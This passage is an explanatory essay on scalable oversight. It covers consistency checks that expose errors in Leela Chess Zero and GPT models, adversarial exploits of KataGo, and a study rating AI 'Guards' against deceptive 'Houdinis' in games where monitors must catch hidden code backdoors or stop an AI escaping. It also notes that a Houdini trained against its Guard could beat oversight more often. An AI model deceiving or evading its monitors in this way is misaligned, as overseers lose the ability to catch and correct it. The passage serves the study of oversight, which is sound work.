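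$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots)$$

Here *P* is a relation a person can verify between the inputs, and *Q* is a relation the correct answers must satisfy if *P* holds. If the model's answers break *Q*, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, with 400 positions searched per evaluation. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Each check compared two positions that should have the same value:

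| Positions compared | Number tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The same position with the two sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

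These failures are rare but can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move that was a blunder. Once Black had played it, the estimate fell to 0%. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A targeted search for failures, which kept changing positions to make the inconsistency larger, found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

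Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, written in 1,220 variants. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers prompted it to consider both questions together, that rate fell to 2.9%, but the rate of large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers treat the result as only slight evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't fix others, but the result fits what happened when KataGo's developers fixed one ring at a time.

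In legal decisions, the checks exposed errors that anyone can understand. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with changed criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse.

Consistency checks miss errors that a system makes in every case being compared. Rotating the board, for example, would probably not have exposed KataGo's flaw, because rotation preserves the ring and KataGo would have misjudged it in every orientation. The Go team did use a consistency check when it changed the colour of one stone to open or close a ring, but by then it already knew that rings mattered.

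Comparing KataGo's estimates from one turn to the next would have worked better, because a sudden collapse is strong evidence that one of the two estimates was wrong. But an overseer first has to reach a position where the estimate collapses. If threatened rings come up in one ordinary game in 1,000, the overseer would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one. The adversary produced them in nearly every game. Consistency checks can replace part of the verdict, but the overseer still needs a search to find these positions.

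### Oversight as a rated contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles in four games, and each model got a separate Elo rating for each role. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gave the better answer.

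"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the Guard for the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a strong model is 400 points above a Guard in general ability, and the two are evenly matched when the strong model plays Houdini. Overseeing it directly then works 50% of the time. Now add a model halfway between them, and suppose each point of general ability adds one point in both roles. The Guard has a 200-point advantage in overseeing the middle model, which has the same advantage in overseeing the strong one. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the figure drops to 56%, because the added step lowers the overall chance of success more than the smaller gaps raise it.

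Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of the four games and estimated how often the best number of steps would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side in an argument between two models | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector detects a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
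| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so the figure for that game is less encouraging than it looks. All four estimates assume that the fitted lines hold and that the steps are independent. The researchers also told the Houdinis to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive during training may behave differently.

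The Go results support this approach's use of a separate rating for each role, since a model can be strong in general and weak at a particular task, as KataGo is at defending rings. But the fitted curves assume that skill in a role never falls as general ability rises. That assumption can fail in Go, where the team's transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger.

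The adversary doesn't fit the curves. In ordinary play it is more than 4,000 Elo points below KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a curve fitted to normal Go programs would give it practically no chance. Yet it wins 97% of their games because it trained against that one opponent. None of the Guards had trained to catch a particular Houdini, so a specialised overseer might do much better than the estimates in the table. A Houdini that had trained against its Guard might also do much better, and oversight would then succeed less often than estimated.

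### Finding the cases where people are right

People can improve on a stronger AI judge only where it is wrong and they are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this was true of only 8.9% of the test items, so even a perfect rule for choosing whom to believe would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining the human and AI judgements gained 0.4 points.

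A more selective method is to ask people only when the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports this, since it found that an AI rater did worse than human raters when the AI's confidence was low. It also proposes giving the human raters an AI assistant that points out flaws, but notes that nobody had yet studied what kind of help works best in cases where the AI is unsure.

A rule that sent an overseer only the positions KataGo was uncertain about would have failed, because it would have left the decisions about the ring of stones to KataGo. Low confidence can identify errors that a system partly detects, but the cyclic strategy relied on errors that KataGo made with full confidence.

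The adversary solved this problem by changing which positions came up. In ordinary games, a 6 dan might wait years to see a position where he was clearly right about a group and KataGo was wrong. The adversary produced thousands of these positions, and Pelrine could then see what they had in common. A similar search for cases where a language model is wrong and people are right would be valuable, but it would need some way to tell that the people are right. The rules settled that in Go, whereas many of the tasks people now give to AI systems can be judged only by the same people whose judgement the search is supposed to help.
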